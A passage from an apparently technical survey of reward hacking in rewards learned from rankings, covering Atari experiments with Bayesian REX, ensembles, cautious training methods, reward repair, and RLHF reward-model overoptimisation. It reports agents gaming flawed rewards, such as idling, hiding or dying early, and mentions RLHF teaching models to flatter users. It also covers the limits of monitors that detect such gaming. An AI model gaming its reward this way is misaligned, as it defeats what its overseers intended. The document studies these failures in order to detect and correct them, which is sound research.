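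| Fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| Shoots the player's own shelters | 80 | 712 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| Dodges and misses on purpose | 0 | 867 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
| Dodges without firing | 0 | 722 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| Steers into enemy fire | 0 | 266 | −13.2 | – |

Over whole runs, hiding has the second-best bound, ahead of two ways of playing that score hundreds of points. Ranking by the mean also wrongly puts hiding ahead of those two. Brown and colleagues therefore cut every run to its first 600 steps, which removes any reward for surviving longer. The three ways of playing that concentrate on shooting aliens then have the three best bounds. Firing rapidly still has a slightly better bound than shooting two columns, despite its lower score. However, the scores in the table are for whole runs, so this order may be right for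 the first 600 steps.

Dividing a whole run's return by its length would not have had the same effect. The player who hides earns a mean predicted reward of 0.054 per step in the first 600 steps and 0.150 per step after that, although the player's behaviour has not improved. The learned reward apparently rises with signs that the game has gone on for a while, so clips need to have the same length and come from the same stage of the game.

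Cutting the runs also discards useful information. Dying early is a fault in Space Invaders, but the player that steers into enemy fire lasts only 266 steps, too few to be included in the comparison. A policy could also play well for 600 steps and then hide for the rest of the game, which the clips would not show. Equal-length clips are best used alongside whole runs, to show how much of a policy's advantage comes from the length of its runs.

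In two other games, the researcher's runs already had equal lengths, and the bounds ranked them correctly. In Beam Rider, a player who moved and shot constantly but tried not to hit anything had a bound of 2.4, compared with 5.8 for good play and 4.5 for an honest but poor attempt. In Enduro, where the aim is to overtake other cars, good driving had a bound of −113.2 and ramming other cars had the lowest, −214.3. The means gave the same order in both games.

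In Enduro, even good driving had a negative bound, so a negative bound alone is not a warning. The results also suggest a second false alarm. No-Op's bound was −31.7, well above that of the human driver, who scored 177 points in a run of almost the same length. The means were nearly equal, at 246 and 247. If both bounds come from the same posterior samples, as they appear to, doing nothing ranked as safer than competent human driving. The demonstrations all came from trained agents, and a person probably drives in ways those agents never did.

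### Ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues also tried two common alternatives to MCMC for getting a range of possible rewards, using the same demonstrations. For an ensemble, they trained five T-REX networks from different random starting points and on different clips. For dropout, they trained one network while randomly switching off half of its last-layer weights, then evaluated each policy with 50 random patterns of missing weights.

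The table shows whether No-Op's bound was lower than the bounds of all four checkpoints. The last row shows how often the bound was higher for the best checkpoint than for the worst.

| Game | Bayesian REX | Five-network ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breakout | No | Yes | No |
| Enduro | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seaquest | No | Yes | No |
| Space Invaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
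| No-Op below all checkpoints | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Best checkpoint above worst | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The ensemble flagged No-Op in every game, but it also gave low bounds to some good policies. In Beam Rider, its bound was −120 for checkpoint A and −304 for checkpoint D, which scores almost six times as much as A. The two policies trained with Bayesian REX scored more than 5,000 but had bounds below −2,000. In Space Invaders, the two Bayesian REX policies scored 1,144 and 928, but their bounds of −392 and −387 were below No-Op's −312, so a user relying on the bounds would have chosen No-Op over either of them.

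Run length probably explains much of this. Training on equal-length clips doesn't determine the constant part of the reward per step, so five T-REX networks can easily learn five different constants. The resulting disagreement grows with each step, from negligible in a short game to enormous over 99,994 steps. An ensemble would then flag nearly any policy that survives for a long time, whether or not it plays well.

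In Seaquest, the ensemble seems to penalise survival. The three better checkpoints live about twice as long as the worst one, but all three have lower predicted returns. No-Op, which lives longest, has the lowest. An agent trained on the average of such rewards would have an incentive to die quickly. When Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the ensemble's reward, it scored 0, even though the ensemble had correctly ranked No-Op last.

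Dropout had the opposite problem, giving No-Op a much higher bound than any checkpoint. In Seaquest, No-Op's bound was 10,479, while no checkpoint's exceeded 214. In Breakout, No-Op's bound was 3,912, compared with 28.5 for the best checkpoint. Brown and colleagues cite an argument that dropout doesn't measure the right kind of uncertainty, because its spread need not shrink as the learner gets more data. Each dropout sample also uses a random half of one network's weights, which is not the same as a reward that fits the ranking.

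The bounds are not fully comparable across the three methods. The ensemble and dropout bounds come from individual runs, so they include luck as well as uncertainty about the reward, while Bayesian REX averages the runs first. The Breakout No-Op run also lasted 7,000 steps for Bayesian REX and 99,994 for the other two. A longer run would probably not have helped Bayesian REX. If a motionless screen earns the same reward at every step, running for 99,994 steps would multiply both the mean and the bound by 14. The bound would then rise from 1 to about 14, which is higher than any checkpoint's.

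### When the features leave something out

The test can't detect a missing feature, because all of Bayesian REX's samples share one set of features. Suppose that in the example with hits and minutes, minutes alive is the only feature. A weight vector of length 1 is then either +1 or −1. The three demonstrations lasted 2, 3 and 5 minutes, from worst to best, so +1 orders every pair correctly and −1 orders none correctly. With equal prior probabilities and β = 1, the posterior probability of −1 is only 0.2%.

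Idling for 30 minutes therefore has a bound of 30, and good play, which lasts 10 minutes, has a bound of 10. The mean for idling is 29.9, almost the same as its bound, so comparing the two would not flag it. With both features, the same three demonstrations gave idling a bound of −15 and good play a bound of 3.7. Replacing VaR with CVaR doesn't help, because idling still has a bound of 27 and good play a bound of 9. Collecting more demonstrations in which better players survive longer would only make the learner more confident.

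Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for groups of evaluators that score the same behaviour. Suppose that each score is the true quality q plus that evaluator's error e. For any function h,

$$q + e = (q + h) + (e - h)$$

so raising the true quality by h and lowering every evaluator's error by h leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores and the disagreement between them therefore can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Someone has to compare the scores with outside evidence, or assume something about the errors. In the example, h is the missing reward for hits.

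Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding more evaluators. If the errors of J evaluators have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five reward networks whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent networks. In a test with real evaluators of language model answers, Afrin and Shihab estimated that panels of four were worth about 1.5.

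A similar failure occurs in models that predict the effects of a robot's actions. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. They used disagreement between the networks as an alarm, set to go off in 5% of normal runs. When they made the floor slippery, the prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement fell by 23% and the alarm went off in only 2% of runs. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement by 13%.

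The networks' input contained the information needed to detect the slippery floor, since a separate classifier using the same image features could distinguish slippery runs from normal ones fairly well. The prediction networks had not learned to use the block's past motion, which had been redundant in training. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not fix this. Comparing each prediction with what happened next did detect the change, as this measure of surprise doubled. A learned reward has no such automatic check, because running the policy doesn't reveal its true reward.

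Researchers have known about the missing-feature problem for years. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) made a robot learn less from a person's correction when none of the robot's features could explain the correction, but left detecting and identifying the missing feature as an open problem. Brown and colleagues also listed it as future work in 2020. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs questions at features whose importance is unclear from the person's input, but it assumes someone has already supplied a list of candidate features.

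### Deciding whether to trust a policy

The Atari results suggest a procedure that doesn't need the true score:

1. **Try some policies that are certainly useless.** Include one that does nothing and one that does the opposite of the task. If any of them has a better bound than the best demonstration, the bound is unreliable for this task. This would have exposed the problem in Seaquest.
2. **Compare the new policy with the best demonstration.** Under each sampled reward, subtract the demonstration's return from the policy's, then take the mean and the 5th percentile of the differences. Reject the policy if the mean is negative. Flag it if the mean is positive but the 5th percentile is negative.
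3. **Repeat the comparison on clips of equal length.** Take them from several stages of the game. If the policy's advantage disappears, it probably came from surviving longer, and a person has to decide whether that is worth anything.
4. **Watch some runs, even if the policy passes.** A person can notice a missing feature, such as hits, that none of the sampled rewards includes.

In the second step, bounding the difference is better than comparing two separate bounds, because the worst 5% of rewards for one policy may not be the worst 5% for the other. The first step can miss a bad reward. The five-network ensemble would pass a check against No-Op in every game, but its reward still produced a useless agent in Seaquest.

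A policy that passes a test for reward hacking early in training needs another test later, and so does any larger or longer-trained replacement. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied agents of increasing ability in four environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly once they passed a certain level of ability. To catch such changes, they proposed anomaly detection, which looks for policies that behave unusually.

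A flag shows that plausible rewards disagree about a policy and that the ranking doesn't settle whether the policy is good, but it doesn't prove reward hacking. If predicted returns are roughly normally distributed, the Beam Rider posterior gives No-Op a 48% chance of being worth less than the best checkpoint's mean. The corresponding probability for the excellent Breakout policy is 38%. Both policies deserve a flag on this evidence, but a user couldn't tell from the two probabilities that No-Op scores 0 and the Breakout policy scores 401.

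A pass is weaker evidence than a flag, since the samples may agree only because they share the same error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a limit for a related case, in which a program checks a language model's answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. A monitor that sees only the training record and the program's verdicts can't detect accepted errors any more often than it raises false alarms, because the record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct. A person's rankings contain outside information, so this limit doesn't apply directly to Bayesian REX. But once the learner has used the rankings, drawing more samples adds no information about what the person wants.

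Detectors with access to the true reward have an easier task. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors, two of which directly compare the proxy reward with the true one. That comparison is impossible when rankings are the only evidence of what the person wants. Even with this advantage, the system found only 82% of the hacking in 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks, and only 78% of its flags were correct.

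## Responding to a flagged policy

There are three main ways to respond to a flag. A person can rank some of the policy's runs, which adds evidence that the original ranking lacked. The learner can train a different policy that performs acceptably under nearly all the plausible rewards. Or, if the reward is mostly right, someone can keep it and correct it only where it goes wrong.

### Ranking the suspect runs

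Brown and colleagues tried adding rankings in Breakout, where their test had wrongly flagged the excellent MAP policy. They ranked one run from that policy above all 12 demonstrations and one run from No-Op below them, then sampled the posterior again.

| Policy | True score | Mean before | Mean after | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
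| Checkpoint D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 26.3 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| MAP policy | 401.0 | 98.2 | 606.8 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| No-Op | 0.0 | 41.2 | −5.0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The mean and the bound now both rank all six tested policies correctly. The added runs came from two of those policies, so their improvement is not independent evidence. But the repair also spread out the four checkpoints, which supplied no new runs.

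In Seaquest, where No-Op had passed the test easily, Brown and colleagues added a single 3,000-step clip of No-Op. No-Op's bound then fell from 842.5 to −578.2, below every checkpoint's. However, the best checkpoint's mean also fell, from 55.8 to 3.2, which put it slightly below two weaker checkpoints. Most of the old reward had been for survival, and little reward remained without that part.

The earlier example with hits and minutes alive shows how one label can do so much. Idling for 30 minutes had a mean value of 14.6, compared with 9.7 for good play. Suppose that a person ranks idling below the worst demonstration, which had one hit in two minutes. Under the 45° reward, that demonstration is worth 2.1 and idling 21.2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the person's answer a probability of about one in 200 million. The 90° and 120° rewards fit even worse. Only two rewards remain plausible: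 the −30° reward, which penalises time, with a probability of 0.40, and the 0° reward, which counts only hits, with 0.60. The mean value of idling is now

$$0.40 \times (-15) + 0.60 \times 0 = -6$$

and that of good play is 7.5, so an agent choosing by the mean reward would play.

However, the mean reward now subtracts 0.2 points per minute. An agent trained on it would score higher by ending the game whenever it expected less than about one hit every five minutes. To prevent this, the person could also rank a long run with several hits, say four in 30 minutes, above the worst demonstration. That label practically eliminates the −30° reward. The same effect may explain why the Breakout repair worked better than the Seaquest one. Both runs added in Breakout were very long, but one was good and the other useless, so together they distinguished skill from survival.

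The Atari prior forbids a negative return for the lowest-ranked run. If an added idle run is now ranked lowest, this rule excludes every reward that penalises idling overall. No-Op's negative returns after the repair suggest that Brown and colleagues did not apply the rule to the added runs, but anyone repeating the method should check this.

Adding rankings can't supply a missing feature. If minutes alive is the only feature in the example, ranking idling last makes a reward of −1 per minute almost certain, even though that reward puts all three original demonstrations in the wrong order. If a correct new label makes the learner misorder pairs it previously ordered correctly, a relevant feature is probably missing.

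### Finding the behaviour to ask about

A more basic objection is that someone has to recognise the exploit before ranking it last. Brown and colleagues tried No-Op because they knew most learned Atari rewards favour long games. A person who doesn't know this might never test No-Op, and might mistake an agent dodging between firing lanes for a skilled player.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a partial answer. Their method, ActiveVaR, looks for situations in which the current policy could be losing the most. It works with Bayesian IRL on ordinary demonstrations, as follows:

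1. Sample rewards from the posterior and compute the best policy for the MAP reward.
2. For each possible starting state and each sampled reward, compute the loss from following the current policy instead of the best one for that reward.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the losses in each state, and ask the person about the state where it is highest.
4. Add the answer to the data and repeat until the highest percentile falls below a chosen limit.

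The person can answer by giving the correct action. Alternatively, the robot can run its policy from that state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. The person then only has to recognise bad behaviour, without demonstrating good behaviour or guessing where the policy might fail.

ActiveVaR ignores uncertainty that does not affect the choice of policy. In one small grid, every path from some states crossed blue squares, whose reward was unknown. A method based on action uncertainty queried two of these states in a row. ActiveVaR queried one and then a state near a yellow square, where the answer could change the route.

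On 8×8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than random questions or the uncertain-action method when the person supplied actions. When the person marked good and bad parts of a run, a method based on information gain needed fewer questions than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. In a setting with few informative states, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

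This approach doesn't work directly for Atari games, where computing the loss takes too long. A faster substitute would be to show the person clips whose predicted returns vary most across the samples. Both methods choose questions based on disagreement among the sampled rewards. If every sampled reward favours idling, as in Seaquest, an idle policy has little loss under any of them, and both methods stop generating questions.

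### Training for the bad cases

When nobody is available to rank more runs, the learner can use the posterior to train a more cautious policy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose an objective called BROIL that combines the average value with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big]$$

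With α = 0.95, CVaR covers the worst 5% of the posterior. The user chooses λ. At λ = 1 the learner maximises the mean reward, as Bayesian REX can, and at λ = 0 it maximises CVaR alone. Before anyone ranked idling in the example, idling had a mean of 14.6 and a CVaR of −15, while good play had a mean of 9.7 and a CVaR of 3.7. With this objective, the learner picks good play over idling for any λ below about 0.79, without needing another label.

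BROIL uses CVaR instead of VaR partly because optimising a policy for VaR is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. CVaR can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

and a policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts. For a task with finitely many states and known dynamics, the whole problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Tasks with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

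In one test task, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. The policy never replaces parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in middle-aged machines and always in the oldest. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases with a small loss in average value.

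The learner can also apply the objective to the difference between its policy's value and the demonstrator's, instead of to its policy's value alone. This can change which behavior counts as cautious. In a grid where the demonstrator avoided red squares, the policy trained for the worst-case value took a shortcut through one, because some plausible rewards also penalized white squares heavily, which made a long detour risky too. The policy trained on the difference avoided red completely, because entering red could make it worse than the demonstrator. Training on the difference seems safer for a robot replacing a person who already does the job adequately.

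### A version for larger tasks

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to tasks with continuous movement and unknown dynamics. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the runs under every sampled reward, and finds the cutoff σ* that maximises the CVaR formula. It then improves the policy by an ordinary reinforcement learning step in which each reward Rᵢ has the weight

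$$P(R_i)\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\big[J_{R_i}(\pi) \le \sigma^*\big]\right)$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 for rewards under which the policy currently does badly and 0 for the others. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, those rewards get a factor of 4.8 and the others get 0.8. As the policy improves on some rewards, others become the worst cases. Scoring the runs under many rewards takes more computation, but the robot doesn't have to collect extra runs.

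Javed and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to pick up trash in a white area without entering the surrounding grey area. The robot learned from only three comparisons between human-controlled runs.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Single fitted reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX, mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

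The better runs spent more time in the white area, so the mean reward gave being there about as much weight as picking up trash. An agent could therefore get a high reward by just staying there. But many of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, and under those only collecting trash was rewarded. Training the robot to account for these bad cases made it safer and more productive.

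In a second test, a robot arm learned from five comparisons in which no run entered one region of the table. That region later lay on the way to the target. With PG-BROIL, the arm spent 1.7 steps per episode there, compared with 13.5 with Bayesian REX, and reached the target at least as well. In Atari boxing, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it received, while none of the five other methods had a margin above 1.7.

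Javed and colleagues report results with λ at 0.8 for the trash robot, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for boxing. The trash and boxing values were the best of several settings, which a user without the true reward couldn't identify. Very low values can also make training unstable, because only a few rewards then affect each step. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

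### The cost of caution

In the navigation task, crossing a patch of rough ground was favourable on average but carried a 5% chance of a large penalty. Cautious robots took the long way round, as intended, but the detour is a waste if the ground is harmless. The BROIL paper gives the more extreme example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway, and warns that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

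With the Breakout posterior from before the repair, choosing by BROIL score can lose hundreds of game points. At λ = 0.8, the MAP policy's BROIL score is at most 0.8 × 98.2 − 0.2 × 370.2 = 4.5, because its CVaR is no higher than its bound of −370.2. Checkpoint D, with a mean of 13.9, gets about 12 if its CVaR is close to its bound of 6.2. A learner choosing between them would then take D, which scores 41 points in the game, over the MAP policy, which scores 401. A person ranking one run of each would have chosen correctly in a few minutes.

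### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies caution to each action instead of to the whole policy. The method, UARD, trains several estimates of an action's future reward and also collects ratings from several annotators. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

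where μ is the average estimate, σ_m is the disagreement between the estimates and σ_h is the disagreement between the annotators. Here λ sets the strength of the discount, and α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement. With λ = 2 and both weights at 0.5, an action with an estimated value of 10 and disagreements of 2 each scores only 2, so the agent prefers a certain 3.

The formula works only for positive values. If all the options have negative values, an uncertain −10 becomes −2 and ranks above a certain −3, so the agent prefers the riskier action. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would avoid this reversal, although Singha argues that subtraction makes training less stable.

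On a 10×10 grid with three traps that paid a misleading reward, UARD reduced trap visits over the last 100 episodes from 4,289.5 to 274 (93.6%). On a smaller grid, the agent visited the trap 16.2 times per episode with ordinary learning, 13.5 times when disagreement was measured without discounting, and close to zero times with the full method. But with the full method its average true return was still −4.0, although the goal was worth 10. It had learned to avoid the trap but not to do the task reliably. Learning was also slow, as the reward curve rose sharply only after about 400 of the 500 episodes.

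The annotators were programs that Singha designed to disagree about the traps. One gave the traps a moderately attractive reward, and another rated them almost at random. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can use disagreement that coincides with the reward's errors, but not that disagreement between real annotators will coincide with them. Singha explicitly assumes that the reward's error is bounded by a function of the two uncertainties. The Seaquest posterior violates this assumption, because its samples shared a large error.

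### Training against every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* doesn't use a posterior at all. It starts from one proxy and a reference policy, and considers every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The learner maximises its return under the worst of these rewards. If the true reward is one of them, and the new policy never leaves the territory of the reference policy, then its improvement over that policy is at least

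$$r\,\bar R - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar R^2}$$

Both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. R̄ is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² is 0 if the two policies visit the same states and actions equally often, and it rises steeply if the new policy often visits ones that the reference policy rarely does.

Suppose r = 0.8. A policy with R̄ = 0.5 and χ² = 0.5 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Harder optimisation might raise R̄ to 1 and χ² to 5. The proxy reward has doubled, but the guarantee has fallen to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the policy may now be worse than the reference.

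In five tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, this method had competitive true returns and better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises χ² while trusting a single proxy. The main difficulty is choosing r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. The experiments tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

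The guarantee also covers only states that the reference policy visits. In theory, the worst-case reward in any other state has no lower bound, so the learner should avoid such states. In practice, a neural network estimates how unfamiliar each state is, and some trained policies still entered states that the reference policy never visited. Training that network more reduced the problem, but the worst-case scores exclude the runs that entered such states, where exploitation is most likely.

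Considering every correlated reward can also be too pessimistic. A second version is limited to weighted sums of known features, which rules out strange rewards and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation used features that were missing during training.

### Repairing the proxy

Cautious training leaves the faulty reward in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents PBRR (preference-based reward repair), which keeps the original proxy and learns a correction g from new comparisons:

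$$\hat R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

PBRR also needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre. In each round, the learner trains a policy on the corrected reward, and a person compares runs of the trained policy with runs of the reference policy. The comparison makes it easier to see whether the trained policy is exploiting an error. The learner then fits g and starts the next round.

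A comparison alone doesn't say how to correct the reward. Suppose that a proxy pays 1 point per hit and 1 per minute alive, so idling for 30 minutes earns 30 and good play earns 20. When a person prefers good play, the learner could raise its reward or lower the reward for idling. PBRR favours lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high somewhere. It minimises

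$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

where g(τ) is the total correction over a run. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second keeps the correction small on pairs that the original proxy already ordered correctly. The third keeps it small on the better run of every other pair, so most of the change falls on the worse run. In the example, the network could learn a penalty for minutes spent without firing and leave the rest of the reward alone. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the learner can still raise rewards that are too low.

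The tests used four tasks with proxies known to cause hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Behaviour it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block a motorway ramp |
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts treatment cost first | The patient's health suffers |
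| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler | The agent never waters them all |

After two updates, PBRR beat every baseline on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic control. The baselines included learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction with the ordinary loss, and keeping the policy close to the reference without new labels. By the end, PBRR matched or beat all of them, and its policies beat the reference policy in every task. PBRR also did at least as well as the baselines when the reference policy was random.

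Both parts of the method mattered. With the ordinary loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower on every task, partly because the corrected reward overvalued the reference policy's bad actions. Adding the new loss to the other repair methods let them match PBRR only on traffic control. The results average three training runs, and a program with access to the true reward supplied all the preferences. Policies trained for longer on the repaired reward did as well or better on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse at insulin dosing.

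Regret is the total value lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. In theory, if returns are weighted sums of known features and people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, regret grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The regret matches that of an earlier method up to a constant factor.

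However, the guarantee requires the learner to compare other policies when the usual pair is not informative enough. Finding those policies is impractical with neural networks, so the experiments did not include this step. A separate theorem covers the version without it, but that theorem assumes unlimited data and error-free preferences based on regret, and it guarantees only that the final policy will be at least as good as the reference.

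### Choosing a response

PBRR's proxy rewards were hand-written, but a reward fitted to rankings could replace them, and a clone of the demonstrator could serve as the reference policy. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, so the last row of the table is partly a guess when applied to ranked demonstrations.

| Response | Human labels | Computation | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
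| Rank the suspect runs | One or two runs per exploit | Minutes of sampling, then a new policy | Exploits nobody recognised, missing features |
| Train cautiously | None for BROIL, several ratings per action for UARD | One policy, scored under many rewards | Errors that all the rewards share, needless caution |
| Repair the proxy | New comparisons in every round | A new policy in every round | Errors that the compared runs don't reveal |

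Ranking should come first whenever a person can judge the behaviour by watching it. It takes the least work and, unlike cautious training, can clear a good policy that the test wrongly flagged.

Cautious training suits cases where mistakes are harmful and nobody can say in advance which rewards are wrong, such as a robot arm working near an object that the demonstrators never touched. It works only if the posterior contains some rewards that score the dangerous behaviour badly. A user can check this before training by scoring a few plainly useless policies.

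Repair makes sense when exploits keep appearing and there is a budget for repeated labelling. It also requires a safe place to run each new policy, because the comparisons come from policies that may still be exploiting the reward.

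## Applying these checks to language models

Developers of language models have the same problem when they learn rewards from ranked answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers train the language model to get high scores. The reward model usually minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss as T-REX, applied to answers instead of trajectories. Its last layer is usually linear, so a developer can freeze the features and sample the final weights, as in Bayesian REX. A developer can also train several reward models, as in the Atari ensembles. Some of the exploits are similar too. For example, reward models often favour long answers, much as the Atari rewards often favoured long games.

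### Overoptimisation and ensembles

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N makes both a good answer and an exploit more likely. If one answer in 200 exploits the reward model, and these answers outscore all others, the developer keeps an exploit 2% of the time when N is 4 and 92% of the time when N is 512.

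Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model, the score it gave kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. This happened with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues scored each answer with several reward models. They used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. This practically eliminated overoptimization for best-of-N sampling and reduced it for reinforcement learning.

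Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less hopeful in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining (the initial training on general text) than when they differed only in the later training on comparisons. But even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all members shared some errors. If people chose the longer answer in most comparisons, every member can learn to reward length, and taking the lowest of their scores won't help.

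### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and lower the scores of unusual answers. Their method, called caution, works as follows:

1. Let the language model answer a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label the answers.
2. Train a small network P to predict T, the internal features that the frozen reward model computes for each answer.
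3. For a new prompt x, generate N answers and give each answer y the score

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

4. Keep the answer with the highest score.

The small network predicts the features well for typical answers and badly for strange ones, so strange answers get a large penalty. Here r(x, y) is the reward model's own score, and the constant λ scales the penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested this with the language model Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the small network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at whichever N worked best and then at N = 512.

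| Task | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Caution, best N | Caution, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better at N = 512. The reward model was so unreliable on those tasks that using its score made the results worse, and caution could not fully correct for this.

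The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how wrong its reward is, so a wrong answer in a familiar style would get little penalty. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, but the answer fell to 996th with the caution penalty. That answer also ignored the required format, so part of the gain may come from favoring correctly formatted answers.

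The choice of features matters. With the same penalty strength, caution scored 81.0% at N = 512, while a version that predicted a random network's features scored 74.9%. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than a simple one, apparently because it also predicted the features of strange answers well.

### Inferring what a model is optimising

An auditor may have a finished model but not the comparisons used to train it. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers the model's objective by pairing its answers with those of the same model before RLHF and treating the post-RLHF answer in each pair as preferred. This gives a posterior over what the model appears to be optimising, which may differ from what people want. If RLHF taught a model to flatter its users, an accurate audit would recover a reward for flattery, and a person would still have to recognise this as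 a fault.

In their main experiment, Bou and colleagues trained models to continue text without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover this reward from pairs of continuations about 20 tokens (word pieces) long. As in Bayesian REX, they modeled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features and used a Bradley-Terry likelihood. They approximated the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight instead of drawing samples by MCMC. This approximation is fast but ignores correlations between the weights. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

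The inferred reward ordered 75% of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. In a second experiment, on helpful answers, it ordered about 73% correctly for both sizes.

Bou and colleagues emphasise how much the posterior narrowed. For the smaller model, the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, a measure of volume, was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. But this measure adds up a contribution from every weight. If the features are the model's 2,048 internal dimensions, the variance of a typical weight changed by a factor of

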